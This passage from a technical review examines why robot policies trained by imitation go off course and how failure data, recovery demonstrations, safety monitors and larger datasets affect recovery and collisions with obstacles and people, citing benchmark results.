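A failed run can contain useful actions as well as mistakes to avoid. Suppose the box drifts to 6 cm from the shelf, the arm brings it back to 9 cm, and the gripper then drops it. The run failed, but a policy can still learn from the middle of it how to bring the box back from 6 cm.

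*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called RISE (Robust Imitation by Stitching from Experts) that looks for such pieces. It gives each step in an expert demonstration a reward of 1 and each step in other data a reward of 0. The other data can be failed attempts or undirected play, in which an operator moves objects around without a set task. Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, so a state has a higher value the sooner a recorded sequence of moves leads from it to the expert's states. The robot draws several candidate actions from a policy trained on all the data and carries out the one with the highest estimated value.

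Pieces of different runs can be joined only where they pass through the same state, and two runs almost never pass through exactly the same one. RISE therefore lets nearby states share actions, by making the policy change smoothly from state to state and by copying actions between states whose camera images look alike. The following success rates are for tasks where the extra data were failed or poor attempts. The first three tasks are simulated, and the last uses a real robot.

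| Task | Cloning expert data | Cloning all data | Reinforcement learning without sharing | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug clean-up | 31.3% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 40.7% |
| Assembly with a tipped piece | 20.0% | 23.3% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| Square peg | 8.0% | 34.0% | 41.3% | 56.0% |
| One-leg furniture assembly | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

RISE did best on all four, though only narrowly on the second. Cloning everything did no harm in simulation, and on the peg task it quadrupled the success rate, presumably because many of the poor attempts were nearly right. On the real robot it reduced success to zero. So the rule that a policy must never copy failures, which Wang and colleagues adopt, is too strict for manipulation, but treating good and bad data alike is risky.

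RISE can also improve from a robot's own attempts. Huang and colleagues sorted a weak policy's runs into successes and failures, retrained the policy and repeated the process. After two rounds, its success rate on a real task with a lampshade rose from 20% to 60% without further demonstrations.

Two features of RISE limit what a policy can learn from it about hazards. A clumsy grasp and a smashed box both get a reward of 0, so nothing marks the smashed box as worse. RISE also shares actions between nearby states, which blurs the boundaries that failures are supposed to reveal. Huang and colleagues warn that the user has to know which parts of a task need precision. Distances of 2 cm and 4 cm from the shelf may look alike in the camera images but call for different actions.

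### A monitor that can overrule the policy

TAIL-Safe, Ahmed and Begum's method, leaves the trained policy as it is. It adds a monitor that checks each action before the robot carries it out and changes those that seem likely to end in failure.

The monitor uses three scores, which measure whether the target object is visible to the camera, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network combines the scores into one number, h, which is positive when the task still looks achievable. The network varies the weights during the task because the gripper hides the object just as it closes. With equal weights, the monitor classified none of the successful test runs as safe.

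A second network then learns Q(s, a), the lowest value of h from the present action to the end of the run:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = min(h(sₜ, aₜ), γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)),

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, which lets many good steps outweigh one disaster. If h takes the values 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 1.0 but the minimum is −0.2, and the monitor would object from the first step.

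The network needs examples of failure to learn where Q changes sign. Ahmed and Begum built a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes, moved the objects by up to 5 cm and 30 degrees, and ran the policy about 500 times for each task. The policy failed in roughly 40% of these runs. On the real robot, the monitor allows any action for which Q is at least zero. If Q is negative, the monitor adjusts the action in small steps, in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or the monitor has tried ten times.

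That last part works only if Q has a clear slope. In one test from 200 unsafe starting states, a plain version of Q was so flat that following its slope led back to safety in only 20% of cases. Ahmed and Begum raised this to 35% by limiting how abruptly Q could change, and to 100% by training it to peak at actions from successful runs and fall away on either side.

The system was tested on picking a sweet from a cluttered table and on moving an object to a bowl, with the objects displaced as in training. In 50 real runs of each task, the policy succeeded 20% to 25% of the time without the monitor and every time with it. Fifty successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The monitor gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds, during which an arm moving at 20 cm a second would travel about 8 cm.

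A common way to detect trouble without learning from failures is to train several copies of a policy and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Ahmed and Begum compared this method, using five copies, with the monitor. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.525 at telling safe states from unsafe ones, and the monitor scored 0.999. When the policy was about to fail, the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. The result covers only one task, but it suggests that a policy can be consistently wrong in ways that its demonstrations would never reveal.

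### Success is not the same as safety

Most of these methods train a policy to avoid failing at a task, which is different from avoiding harm. Avoiding failure sometimes also prevents harm. In Ahmed and Begum's example, a robot that always succeeds in picking up a glass will not break it through a bad grasp. Amin and colleagues count an espresso run as a failure if the robot drops the portafilter or spills the coffee. But most of the failures in their box-assembly task were timeouts, which hurt nobody.

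RECAP's reward could even discourage caution. If someone reaches for the shelf and the robot waits two seconds, the wait adds 100 steps at 50 steps a second. A value function that was never trained on a hand there will predict the same remaining time before and after the wait, so waiting has an advantage of −100 and will probably get the negative label. Pushing past the hand carries no penalty as long as the run succeeds. A value function trained on many such encounters might account for the delay and not penalize the wait, but it would still not penalize pushing past.

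π0.7 has a related problem, since its prompt asks for a fast run. Its mistake labels could cover near misses, but only if annotators looked for them. TAIL-Safe's three scores do not include distance from a person or the force of a contact, although its design allows for extra criteria. If a hand appeared beside the sweet, steering the arm back towards a successful grasp might be the wrong response.

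This objection applies to the choice of reward, which a designer can change. Wang and colleagues already penalise collisions directly, but their penalty is the same whether the robot bumps into a cardboard box or a child, and they don't penalise near misses. To do better, someone has to decide how bad each kind of harm is and then find instances of it in the recordings.

### Failures that nobody recorded

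A learned detector also depends on the failures in its training data. Ahmed and Begum report that their monitor becomes unreliable when objects lie more than 5 cm or 30 degrees from their usual positions, the limits of the training runs. Even within that range, the simulated copy, which does not model contact and friction, predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Wang and colleagues' critic learned from collisions in a single simulated room, so its training data contains no information about slipping loads.

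Rare harms are the hardest to capture in training data. For box assembly, Amin and colleagues collected 600 autonomous runs in each round. An accident that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 55% chance of not appearing in 600, and if it doesn't appear, a value function trained on those runs would have no examples of it to learn from.

The limit also depends on the arm's speed. If the arm can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 cm to stop from 20 cm a second and 8 cm to stop from 40 cm a second. A collision recorded at the lower speed therefore gives the wrong limit for the higher one. Weight, grip and the shape of the load also affect the limit, and each increases the number of failures needed to find it.

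For some hazards, an engineer can write a rule instead of having the policy learn from failures. A rule that the arm must slow near a person and stop within a certain distance can be written without examples of injuries, as long as the robot can measure the distance. Ahmed and Begum point out that established methods for enforcing such limits require a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, which a policy working from camera images usually lacks. The case for learning from failures is therefore strongest for hazards such as a load starting to slip, where the rule is hard to write and a robot can drop things many times without hurting anyone.

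## Whether more demonstrations of the same kind reach the missing states

More demonstrations can make a robot's policy more accurate along the demonstrated path, so that the robot leaves the path less often, and can show the robot what to do once it has left. Demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong help mainly with accuracy.

In the earlier 500-step task, a policy with an error rate of 0.001 on the demonstrator's states and independent errors has a 39% chance of at least one slip per run. If ten times as many demonstrations cut the error rate to 0.0001, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the policy never recovers from a slip, the expected time off course falls from 107 steps to 12. That improvement would be enough for many jobs.

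When a run still contains a slip, the robot spends almost as long off course as before, averaging 253 steps with the better policy and 271 with the original. The extra recordings added thousands of labels for a box 10 cm from the shelf but none for a box at 6 cm. A robot that makes 1,000 runs a day would slip in about 49 of them instead of 394, but in those 49 it would have no more guidance than before.

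### Density ratios and three regimes

Whether the demonstrations contain the states that follow a slip depends on where the demonstrator went. The density ratio of a state s, introduced earlier, is dπ(s)/dπ*(s). If the policy spends one step in 500 at a clearance of 6 cm and the operators spent one in 50,000 there, the ratio is 100. Let C be the largest ratio over all states. Spencer and colleagues use it to bound the extra cost of behaviour cloning:

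1. On the demonstrator's states, the policy errs at rate ε.
2. The policy visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator did, so on its own states it errs at a rate of at most Cε.
3. Each wrong action adds at most u to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and a run has T steps, so the extra cost is at most TCuε.

The extra cost also cannot exceed T²ε, the quadratic bound that Ross and colleagues give for a policy whose error rate is ε on the expert's states. (Spencer and colleagues restate that bound with the error measured on the policy's own states, but the combined result needs the original condition.) Together they give

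J(π) ≤ J(expert) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

With C = 100, u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the first term is 50 and the second is 250, so coverage cuts the guaranteed worst case to a fifth. This advantage disappears once C × u reaches T. For example, if the expert needs up to 20 bad steps to repair a mistake (u = 20), the first term rises to 1,000 and the bound is the second term, 250.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Enough data then drives ε to zero, and the missing states don't matter because the policy never reaches them. In the hard regime, discussed earlier, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and C is infinite. In the Goldilocks regime, between these two, the learner still cannot represent the expert's policy, but C is finite.

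Their analysis assumes unlimited demonstrations, so outside the easy regime, ε is the error that remains no matter how many more anyone records. In the Goldilocks regime, they propose reweighting the existing recordings. A simulator runs the policy to estimate how often it visits each state, and training multiplies the loss on each recorded state by its density ratio. A recording at 6 cm with a ratio of 100 would count 100 times. With accurate ratios, the extra cost grows only with T, and the expert need not supply more labels. The method cannot help with a state that has no recording, because there is no loss to multiply.

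Even a finite ratio can be too large for more demonstrations to help. Suppose the operators' clearance varies around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, as in the example of disturbed demonstrations. The operators come within 6 cm on about one step in 32,000. If the policy does so on one step in 1,000, the ratio for that region is 32, and a large dataset will contain examples. If the policy comes within 2 cm on one step in 10,000, the ratio is about 160 billion, and no practical amount of recording can be expected to supply examples.

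It is unclear which regime real robots are in. Spencer and colleagues trained behaviour cloning on 25 expert runs for each of several standard simulated tasks, and it nearly always scored within the expert's margin of variation. On a simulated two-legged walker, for example, it scored 5,349 points to the expert's 5,496. They concluded that these benchmarks are in the easy regime and are too simple to show the compounding errors seen on real robots. They suspect that many real robots are in the Goldilocks regime. Success on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that plain demonstrations are enough elsewhere.

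### The chance that a rare event is in the data

Suppose one in 10,000 kept demonstrations contains a near-collision. The chance that a dataset of N demonstrations contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ, which is 37% for N = 10,000 and about 5% for N = 30,000. A dataset the size of DROID, with 76,000 demonstrations, would almost certainly include a few.

One example may not teach the policy much. If each demonstration has 500 steps, 10,000 demonstrations supply five million observation-action pairs. A near-collision that lasts a second contributes 15 of those pairs, or three in a million, so a policy that gets all 15 wrong scores almost as well in training as one that gets them right. Collecting ten times as much data gives ten times as many near-collisions, but their share of the data stays the same. A large network may fit them anyway, and then their absolute number matters more than their share.

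Near-collisions also differ from one another. A robot needs to respond differently to a box drifting towards a shelf than to a hand reaching under the box. If there are 20 kinds, all equally common, each occurs in one demonstration in 200,000. After 30,000 demonstrations, the dataset probably contains some near-collision, but on average 17 of the 20 kinds are missing.

Filtering matters more than the size of the dataset. If inspectors remove every episode with a near-collision, the rate among the remaining demonstrations is zero, and collecting more won't add any. Imperfect inspection has nearly the same effect. If inspectors catch 99 out of 100 near-collisions, the rate falls to one in a million, and a dataset of a million demonstrations, the size of AgiBot World, would still have a 37% chance of containing none. The rate is also zero for events that can't happen where the demonstrations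 are recorded, such as a person walking past the robot in a laboratory that keeps people out of the workspace.

### More laps and more levels

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested the effect of more plain demonstrations when they introduced DAgger. A person steered a kart in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. After each fall, the game put it back in the centre of the track. The learner chose the steering five times a second from a small version of the game image. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

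With behaviour cloning, the kart's falls per lap did not decrease as the expert drove more laps. Ross and colleagues explain that the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from mistakes. DAgger received the same number of labels, but for images from the learner's own driving. After five rounds its kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did.

They found the same stagnation in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the player runs through a level, jumping over gaps and obstacles. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. Each round of training added 5,000 labelled images. The behaviour-cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get past one from right beside it. Training on more levels played by the same expert did not help. With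 DAgger, the player got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labelled the images from those positions and the player learned to get free. The best version of DAgger covered about 3,030 units of a level roughly 4,250 long.

Both learners were linear models, which are very limited by current standards and probably could not represent their experts. A modern network might copy the early jump so reliably that it seldom ended up against the obstacle, but it would still have no example of how to get free if it did. These experiments therefore show that extra demonstrations can be useless to a weak learner, but not how much they would help a strong one.

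### More shirts, or more second attempts

In a more recent comparison, *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained large networks to control real two-armed robots that hang a shirt, seal a container and pack a takeaway box. They began with ordinary demonstrations, then ran the policy and had an operator take over when failure looked imminent. The operator first moved the robot back to a familiar state (a "recovery"), then completed the current part of the task (a "correction"), and the episode ended.

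On the shirt task, the policy trained with recoveries and corrections succeeded more often than one trained on more full demonstrations that took the same amount of human time to record. It also needed at most half the data to reach the same performance. In a simulated assembly task, adding full demonstrations did not steadily reduce the number of runs that failed early, whereas adding recoveries and corrections did.

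The budget counted only what the operators recorded. The team also added the policy's own unaided successes to the training data without counting them toward the budget, so recoveries and corrections may not explain the whole difference.

After five hours of data in total, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system from another laboratory, had reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, about 89 hours. The two systems used different robots and networks, so the comparison within Hu and colleagues' own laboratory is better evidence about the effect of the data, even though its margin is smaller.

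Hu and colleagues argue that recoveries work because moving back is easier than finishing the task. A robot can start inserting a hanger from many positions, but few positions count as having inserted it. A policy that can back out gets another attempt. If each attempt has an even chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time. Like DAgger's guarantee, this works only when the mistake can be repaired.

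*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects of more data most clearly. The researchers tested robots on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes, both from a normal start and from a state in which something had already gone wrong. Each figure below is an average over 80 runs. The human demonstrations are recordings of people doing the task by hand.

| Training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure state |
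|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary robot demonstrations | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| The same, plus 300 ordinary human demonstrations | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries and 300 ordinary human demonstrations | 63.8% | 65.0% |

Adding 300 ordinary demonstrations improved ordinary success but left the recovery rate at zero, while adding 50 demonstrations of recovery improved both. Once the policy had learned some recoveries, ordinary demonstrations also improved its success from the failure states, presumably because a robot that has recovered still has to finish the task.

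The added ordinary demonstrations came from human hands, which move differently from a gripper, so 300 more robot demonstrations might have done better. The failure states in the test also resembled those in the recovery data. Neither point explains why the 300 added demonstrations visibly helped from a normal start but produced no successes in 80 attempts from a failure state.

### When the advantage of recoveries is small

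Two other comparisons give weaker results. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to stack blocks and put a block in a basket, then continued training it on either more successful demonstrations or an equal amount of corrections. In each correction, an operator took over after a missed grasp, a drop or a bad placement and completed the task. The average success rate was about 86% with corrections and 79% with more demonstrations. With 100 trials of each policy, this difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

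Zhao and colleagues also improved a policy in simulation without any recoveries. They identified the types of action at which it often failed and trained it further on matching pieces of successful demonstrations. Average success over five tasks rose from 38.0% to 46.2%, compared with 39.6% when they picked pieces at random from the same demonstrations. Some failures that seem to come from a lack of recoveries may therefore come from too little practice at the hard parts of the task.

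The most direct evidence on plain demonstrations comes from a competition in which one simulated robot had to do 100 household tasks. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report that their 20,000 demonstrations (about 1,950 hours) contained almost no recoveries and that a single failed grasp ended many runs. For a task in which the robot sets up a coffee station, they compared further training on the 200 available demonstrations with training that also included 70 human recoveries. The robot met 36.7% of the task's goals on average with the recoveries and 26.7% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

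As training on the full collection continued, the ordinary policy closed most of the gap on its own, and the team stopped collecting recoveries. The training run covered the collection about once, so more training also meant training on new demonstrations. Larchenko and colleagues suggest that recoveries help undertrained policies most. This fits the view that a good enough policy seldom needs to recover, although their robot was still far from that point, meeting 39.2% of its goals on average over the 100 tasks.

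Training on recoveries can also have side effects. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a simulated test of recovery, reports that adding its recovery data consistently raised scores on its own failure states but made little difference on the standard tasks and sometimes lowered scores. Starting a policy from prepared failures did not reliably teach it to recover from its own. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) found that policies trained on corrections made after an error often performed recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. A needless retreat over an empty floor only wastes time, but it could be dangerous if someone has stepped in behind the arm.

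The recovery states in *LIBERO-RECOVER* cluster around a few critical moments, such as grasping and placing, while ordinary demonstrations spread across the whole workspace. A few recordings at those moments may therefore cover many common failures that ordinary demonstrations sample only thinly.

### Number and variety

Extra demonstrations raise ordinary success, at least at first. In *SuperSuit* (2026), a robot learned to stack crates from teleoperated demonstrations. With 10, 60, 110, 210 and 410 demonstrations, it succeeded in 0, 4, 8, 12 and 15 out of 20 trials. The last 200 demonstrations added three successes, fewer than the four added by the first increase of 50.

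*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separates the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of their variety, on a much larger scale. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. For pouring water and positioning a computer mouse, they varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations of each, then tested the policies in new environments or with new objects.

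The gap between the policies' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law as the number of environments and objects grew. Adding demonstrations helped less, and the benefit soon levelled off. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, scores stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. In another set of 16 environments with four objects each, scores levelled off at 800 demonstrations, although the team had recorded more than 6,400. Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 environments were enough to reach success rates of 85% to 92.5% on four tasks in new environments.

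Other work supports this. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a test of π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, in which performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, though the number of training samples stayed fixed. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) cites evidence that even when every demonstration succeeds, collecting more can make a policy worse by adding redundant or unhelpful behaviour.

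However, more variety is not always better. *DiscoDemo* (2026) describes a program that generates successful demonstrations with an adjustable amount of variety. Policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded most often at an intermediate setting. Their success was more closely related to how much of the range of states the whole dataset covered than to how many different solutions the program found from one starting position.

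These studies vary the surroundings, the objects or the route, and most of them test whether the robot can do the task somewhere new. States in a new setting are a different kind of missing state from those that follow a mistake. Fifty good pours in each of 32 kitchens show the robot many worktops but never a knocked-over glass. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) also warns that varied tasks do not guarantee coverage of the interactions a policy will face.

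Varied demonstrations can still include some states that a policy would otherwise reach only by drifting off course. If operators carry boxes through 32 warehouses, a few aisles will be so narrow that the box passes 4 cm from a shelf. The policy then has examples of what a careful operator does at 4 cm, and can use them if it drifts that close in a wider aisle. Larchenko and colleagues report that their robot, whose demonstrations lacked such variety, scored zero on cooking bacon, down from 0.757 in the previous year's competition. In seven of the ten test runs, the tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in all 199 training demonstrations. The other three runs also scored zero, so the shelf height cannot be the whole explanation. Still, another 199 demonstrations with the tray at the usual height would not have shown the robot where to reach.

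### When more data are no longer the same kind

The best defense of larger datasets is that real collections are never as clean as the theory assumes, because people make mistakes. If a team records enough people in enough places and keeps all the recordings, the data will contain accidental slips and the recoveries that followed.

Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID and found at least one recovery (a return to an earlier state) in 3.68% of episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%. If the same shares hold for all 76,000 successful demonstrations, about 2,800 contain a recovery and 12,600 contain a correction. Those 2,800 recoveries are far more than the 50 that made such a difference in *EgoRecovery*, although Hu and colleagues present the 3.68% as a shortage, and in proportion it is one. But the recoveries are spread over hundreds of scenes and many tasks, so any one task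 may have only a few.

Larger collections of demonstrations may contain many more of the missing states. In 2026, the robotics company Generalist AI announced a model called GEN-1 and reported "emergent behaviors to recover in unexpected scenarios" after about an hour of robot data for each task. According to The Robot Report, the base model was trained on data from devices worn by people carrying out millions of activities, and on no robot data. IoT Tech News reports that a later model, GEN-1.5, joined two demonstrated actions, unzipping a pencil pouch and taking out money, into one continuous task. While doing so, it made error-recovery movements that appeared in neither demonstration.

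Those movements must have come from outside the two recordings. Everyday human activity is a plausible source, since people often drop things, miss and try again. Generalist AI also credits improved algorithms for GEN-1's abilities, so the data may not fully explain them. Either way, the result contradicts the claim that a robot can recover only if somebody demonstrated recovery on that task.

Recordings of people going about their day include mistakes, unlike 89 hours of successful shirt-hanging. The advantage of such recordings is consistent with the sampling argument, because they contain recoveries at a rate well above zero. A team can lose this advantage by filtering out the recoveries. RoboMIND's inspectors reject second attempts at a grasp, so a collection a hundred times larger under that rule would still contain hardly any. Experiments with π0.7 suggest that a team that keeps its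 flawed episodes may also have to label them to benefit.

Most of the recoveries that an unfiltered collection captures by accident are probably from small, harmless mistakes, such as missed grasps and crooked placements, which happen often and let the operator try again. Operators work hard to avoid dropping a heavy load or swinging the robot's arm towards a colleague, so these events are rare even in unfiltered data. Recordings of daily life often show one person reaching across another, but the person who gives way has a light, soft arm. A robot carrying a heavy box would have to start braking much sooner.

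## How trained policies act in states their demonstrations left out

A behaviour-cloned policy always produces an action. Its training does not teach it to stop when the camera images look unlike the demonstrations, so the robot carries out whatever action the network computes from those images. That action may happen to bring the robot back on course, or it may make matters worse. The likely outcome depends partly on whether the policy's own errors or something outside the robot caused the unfamiliar state.

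### Starting a robot in the middle of a mistake

Most tests of robot policies start from a tidy scene, so they show little about how an accurate policy recovers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, built 2,000 scenarios that start after something has gone wrong. Half use LIBERO and half use RoboTwin, two simulated benchmarks of manipulation tasks. On each platform, 800 scenarios are for training and 200 for testing. The method has four steps:

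1. Take a run in which the robot went off course, for example by reaching for the wrong object or losing its grip.
2. Have three annotators choose the recovery point, where the robot is clearly off course and does not get back by itself.
3. Save all the actions up to that point.
4. To test a policy, reset the simulator, replay the saved actions, and then give the policy control, with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps.

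Every policy started from the same state, with the robot's hand and the objects within 2 mm of their original positions. Li and colleagues tested six policies on each platform, from the tasks' normal start and from the recovery points.

| Platform | Policy | Success from the normal start | Success from the recovery point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
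| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| LIBERO | π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.75% | 59.50% |
| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.00% | 49.33% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.33% | 43.20% |
| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.33% | 49.83% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.67% | 33.03% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 34.50% | 32.60% |

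On LIBERO, UnifoLM did best from the normal start but succeeded less than half the time from the recovery points. π0.5 came fourth from the normal start but recovered most often. It beat UnifoLM in recovery by 16 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 24), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. UnifoLM's accuracy keeps it out of trouble in about 99 of 100 runs, as supporters of the "good enough policy" view would hope, but it is a poor predictor of whether UnifoLM will recover when it does get into trouble.

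The success rates of the weaker policies on RoboTwin fell much less. This may be because the replayed actions had already completed part of the task, and because the success rate of a policy that usually fails from the start of the task can't fall as far.

Recovery also depends on the stage of the task. LingBot-VA succeeded in 86% of scenarios where the arm was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in only 22% of those where it was badly positioned while placing one. Fast-WAM succeeded in 65% of the placing scenarios. When placing an object, the robot has to correct its position with the object already in the gripper, rather than by approaching again.

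### Why policies do worst on their own failures

The RoboTwin scenarios all come from failed runs by four of the six policies. Each of those four recovered in only 15% to 20% of the scenarios drawn from its own failures. In each of these four sets, the best other policy recovered in 58% to 70% of scenarios, and the rest recovered in 32% to 60%. A policy therefore tends to fail again in the states where it failed before, even though another policy can recover from many of them. Similarly, in Ahmed and Begum's test of TAIL-Safe, copies of a policy produced the same wrong action.

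However, the way Li and colleagues selected the scenarios exaggerates this contrast. The original policy had already failed once from each state, and the annotators discarded any point from which it recovered, so the selection partly explains its low score. The team also had four policies attempt each candidate scenario five times, and kept it only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. A scenario the original policy failed all five times was therefore kept only if the other three policies succeeded at least twice between them. The figures of 58% to 70% also come from picking the best of five alternatives after seeing the results.

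The same filter makes the overall recovery rates hard to interpret. It removed both slips that almost any policy could correct and states from which almost none could recover. π0.5's chance of recovering from a typical mistake could therefore be higher or lower than its measured rate of 64.4%.

In most of the LIBERO test scenarios, the mistakes were also induced. The team added random noise to the policy's movements during the first 150 steps in 127 of the 200 scenarios, and a person steered the robot into trouble in another 31. The remaining 42 come from ordinary policy runs. Accurate policies rarely fail on their own. UnifoLM fails about once in 85 runs from the normal start, and only five of the test scenarios come from its mistakes.

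Li and colleagues excluded irreversible damage, which is the most important omission for safety. Their test includes a dropped load only if the robot can still finish the task. The score also ignores anything the arm hits along the way, so it measures recovery from off-course states rather than from hazardous ones. Recovering from even these states is not easy. When a person took control at the recovery point in 50 LIBERO scenarios, they completed 82% of them.

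### Rewinding the robot or correcting it

Li and colleagues then tried two ways of helping π0.5 on LIBERO. The first, Reversion, started the policy 30 steps before the recovery point, when less had gone wrong. The second, Correction, kept the same starting state but gave control to another network for 30 steps before π0.5 resumed. That network was a copy of π0.5 trained further on other policies' successful recoveries in scenarios where π0.5 usually failed. In another version of each method, a monitor used the camera images to determine when to intervene.

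| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 64.4% |
| Correction | 71.2% |
| Reversion | 74.0% |
| Correction, timed by the monitor | 75.5% |
| Reversion, timed by the monitor | 77.0% |

Correction supplies the kind of data needed under the first view, but without the monitor it helped by only 7 points. Reversion helped more without new demonstrations, presumably because it returns the robot to earlier states that look more like those π0.5 trained on.

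Reversion can undo more in simulation than it would on a real robot, because restarting the simulator 30 steps earlier puts back the objects as well as the arm. A real arm can retrace its path, as it did when Hu and colleagues' operators backed it into a familiar state, but retracing does not put back a box the arm has dropped.

### Hazards that no error causes

Compounding error starts with a mistake by the policy, so it cannot explain why someone reaches across the arm's path. A small calculation shows how much better imitation can help. Let p be the chance that someone enters the workspace during a run, whatever the robot does. If the policy's slips are independent of the visitor and of one another, the chance that a run includes a slip, a visitor or both is

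1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ(1 − p).

With T = 500 steps, ε = 0.001 and p = 10%, this is 45%. Cutting the error rate to 0.0001 reduces it to 14%, but it stays at 10% even if the policy makes no errors. If nobody came near the robot during recording, the density ratio for states with a visitor is infinite even for that error-free policy.

A person's arrival is also more sudden than drift, because a hand can appear between one observation and the next. A drifting box passes through 9 cm and 8 cm before it reaches 6 cm, so a policy that has learned small corrections has time to use them.

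*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can fail around people without any imitation error. In its 37 simulated tabletop tasks, an animated person does part of the job, temporarily takes an object away, signals what the robot should do, or works nearby. Two scripted programs attempted the tasks. Both were given the exact positions of the objects and used a motion planner to reach them. The program that also received the person's position and activity succeeded in 99% of runs and never touched the person. The other succeeded in 48% and hit the person in 30%. Neither program learned from demonstrations, so the difference comes from the information each had about the person.

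### What policies do when something is in the way

Learned policies often act as if an unfamiliar obstacle were not there. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a real robot arm on 100 demonstrations of moving an object into a bin, with no obstacles. When they placed a cylinder where the arm usually passes, the arm hit it in all 25 runs, sometimes lightly and sometimes knocking it over. The success rate fell only from 64% to 52%, a difference of three runs in 25.

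π0.5, with far more training data behind it, also hits most obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested it on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles. An obstacle stood either close to the target object or in the robot's path. The team added a third condition in which it moved for a second and a half during the run and then stopped. A collision means contact with any object that the robot was not supposed to handle. The table shows the results for π0.5 with no safety filter.

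| Tasks | Collisions, obstacle near target | Success | Collisions, obstacle in path | Success | Collisions, moving obstacle | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.5% | 67.5% | 88.0% | 49.0% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Object | 83.0% | 43.0% | 72.0% | 69.0% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Goal | 95.0% | 51.0% | 64.5% | 66.0% | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Long | 86.0% | 58.5% | 83.5% | 47.0% | 82.0% | 63.5% |

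On the Spatial tasks with a moving obstacle, the robot completed the task in 86.5% of runs, but it completed the task without hitting anything in only 14.5%. The researchers put the obstacles where they would cause trouble, so these rates show how π0.5 responds to an obstacle, not how often it would collide in an ordinary room. Many of the collisions were avoidable. Without changing the policy, Park and colleagues added a filter that steers the gripper away from everything except the target, and collision rates with moving obstacles fell to between 14% and 34%.

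People cause more varied problems, because they change the task as well as getting in the way. In *Tripwire*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) added a simulated person to 42 kitchen tasks. The person might block the robot's route, move an object it needed, close a door it had opened, or work within a metre of it. The strongest of four policies succeeded in 61.9% of runs without the person and 20.8% with the person, whom the robot touched in about half of all runs. Any touch, however light, counted as a failure, so the figures don't measure injury. Some of the drop also comes from the task getting harder, as when the person closes a door. But success was still only 23.8% when the person just stood nearby chopping or peeling.

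Chen and colleagues also ran two π0.5 policies on a real arm, one for hanging a mug and one for hanging a towel, each trained on 100 demonstrations. With nobody in the workspace, the policies succeeded in 12 of 20 runs. They never succeeded when a person blocked the arm.

### How avoiding a person takes the robot off course

A separate controller can stop the arm or move it away from a person, even if no people appeared in the policy's training data. The policy then has to resume the task, and how hard that is depends on what the controller did.

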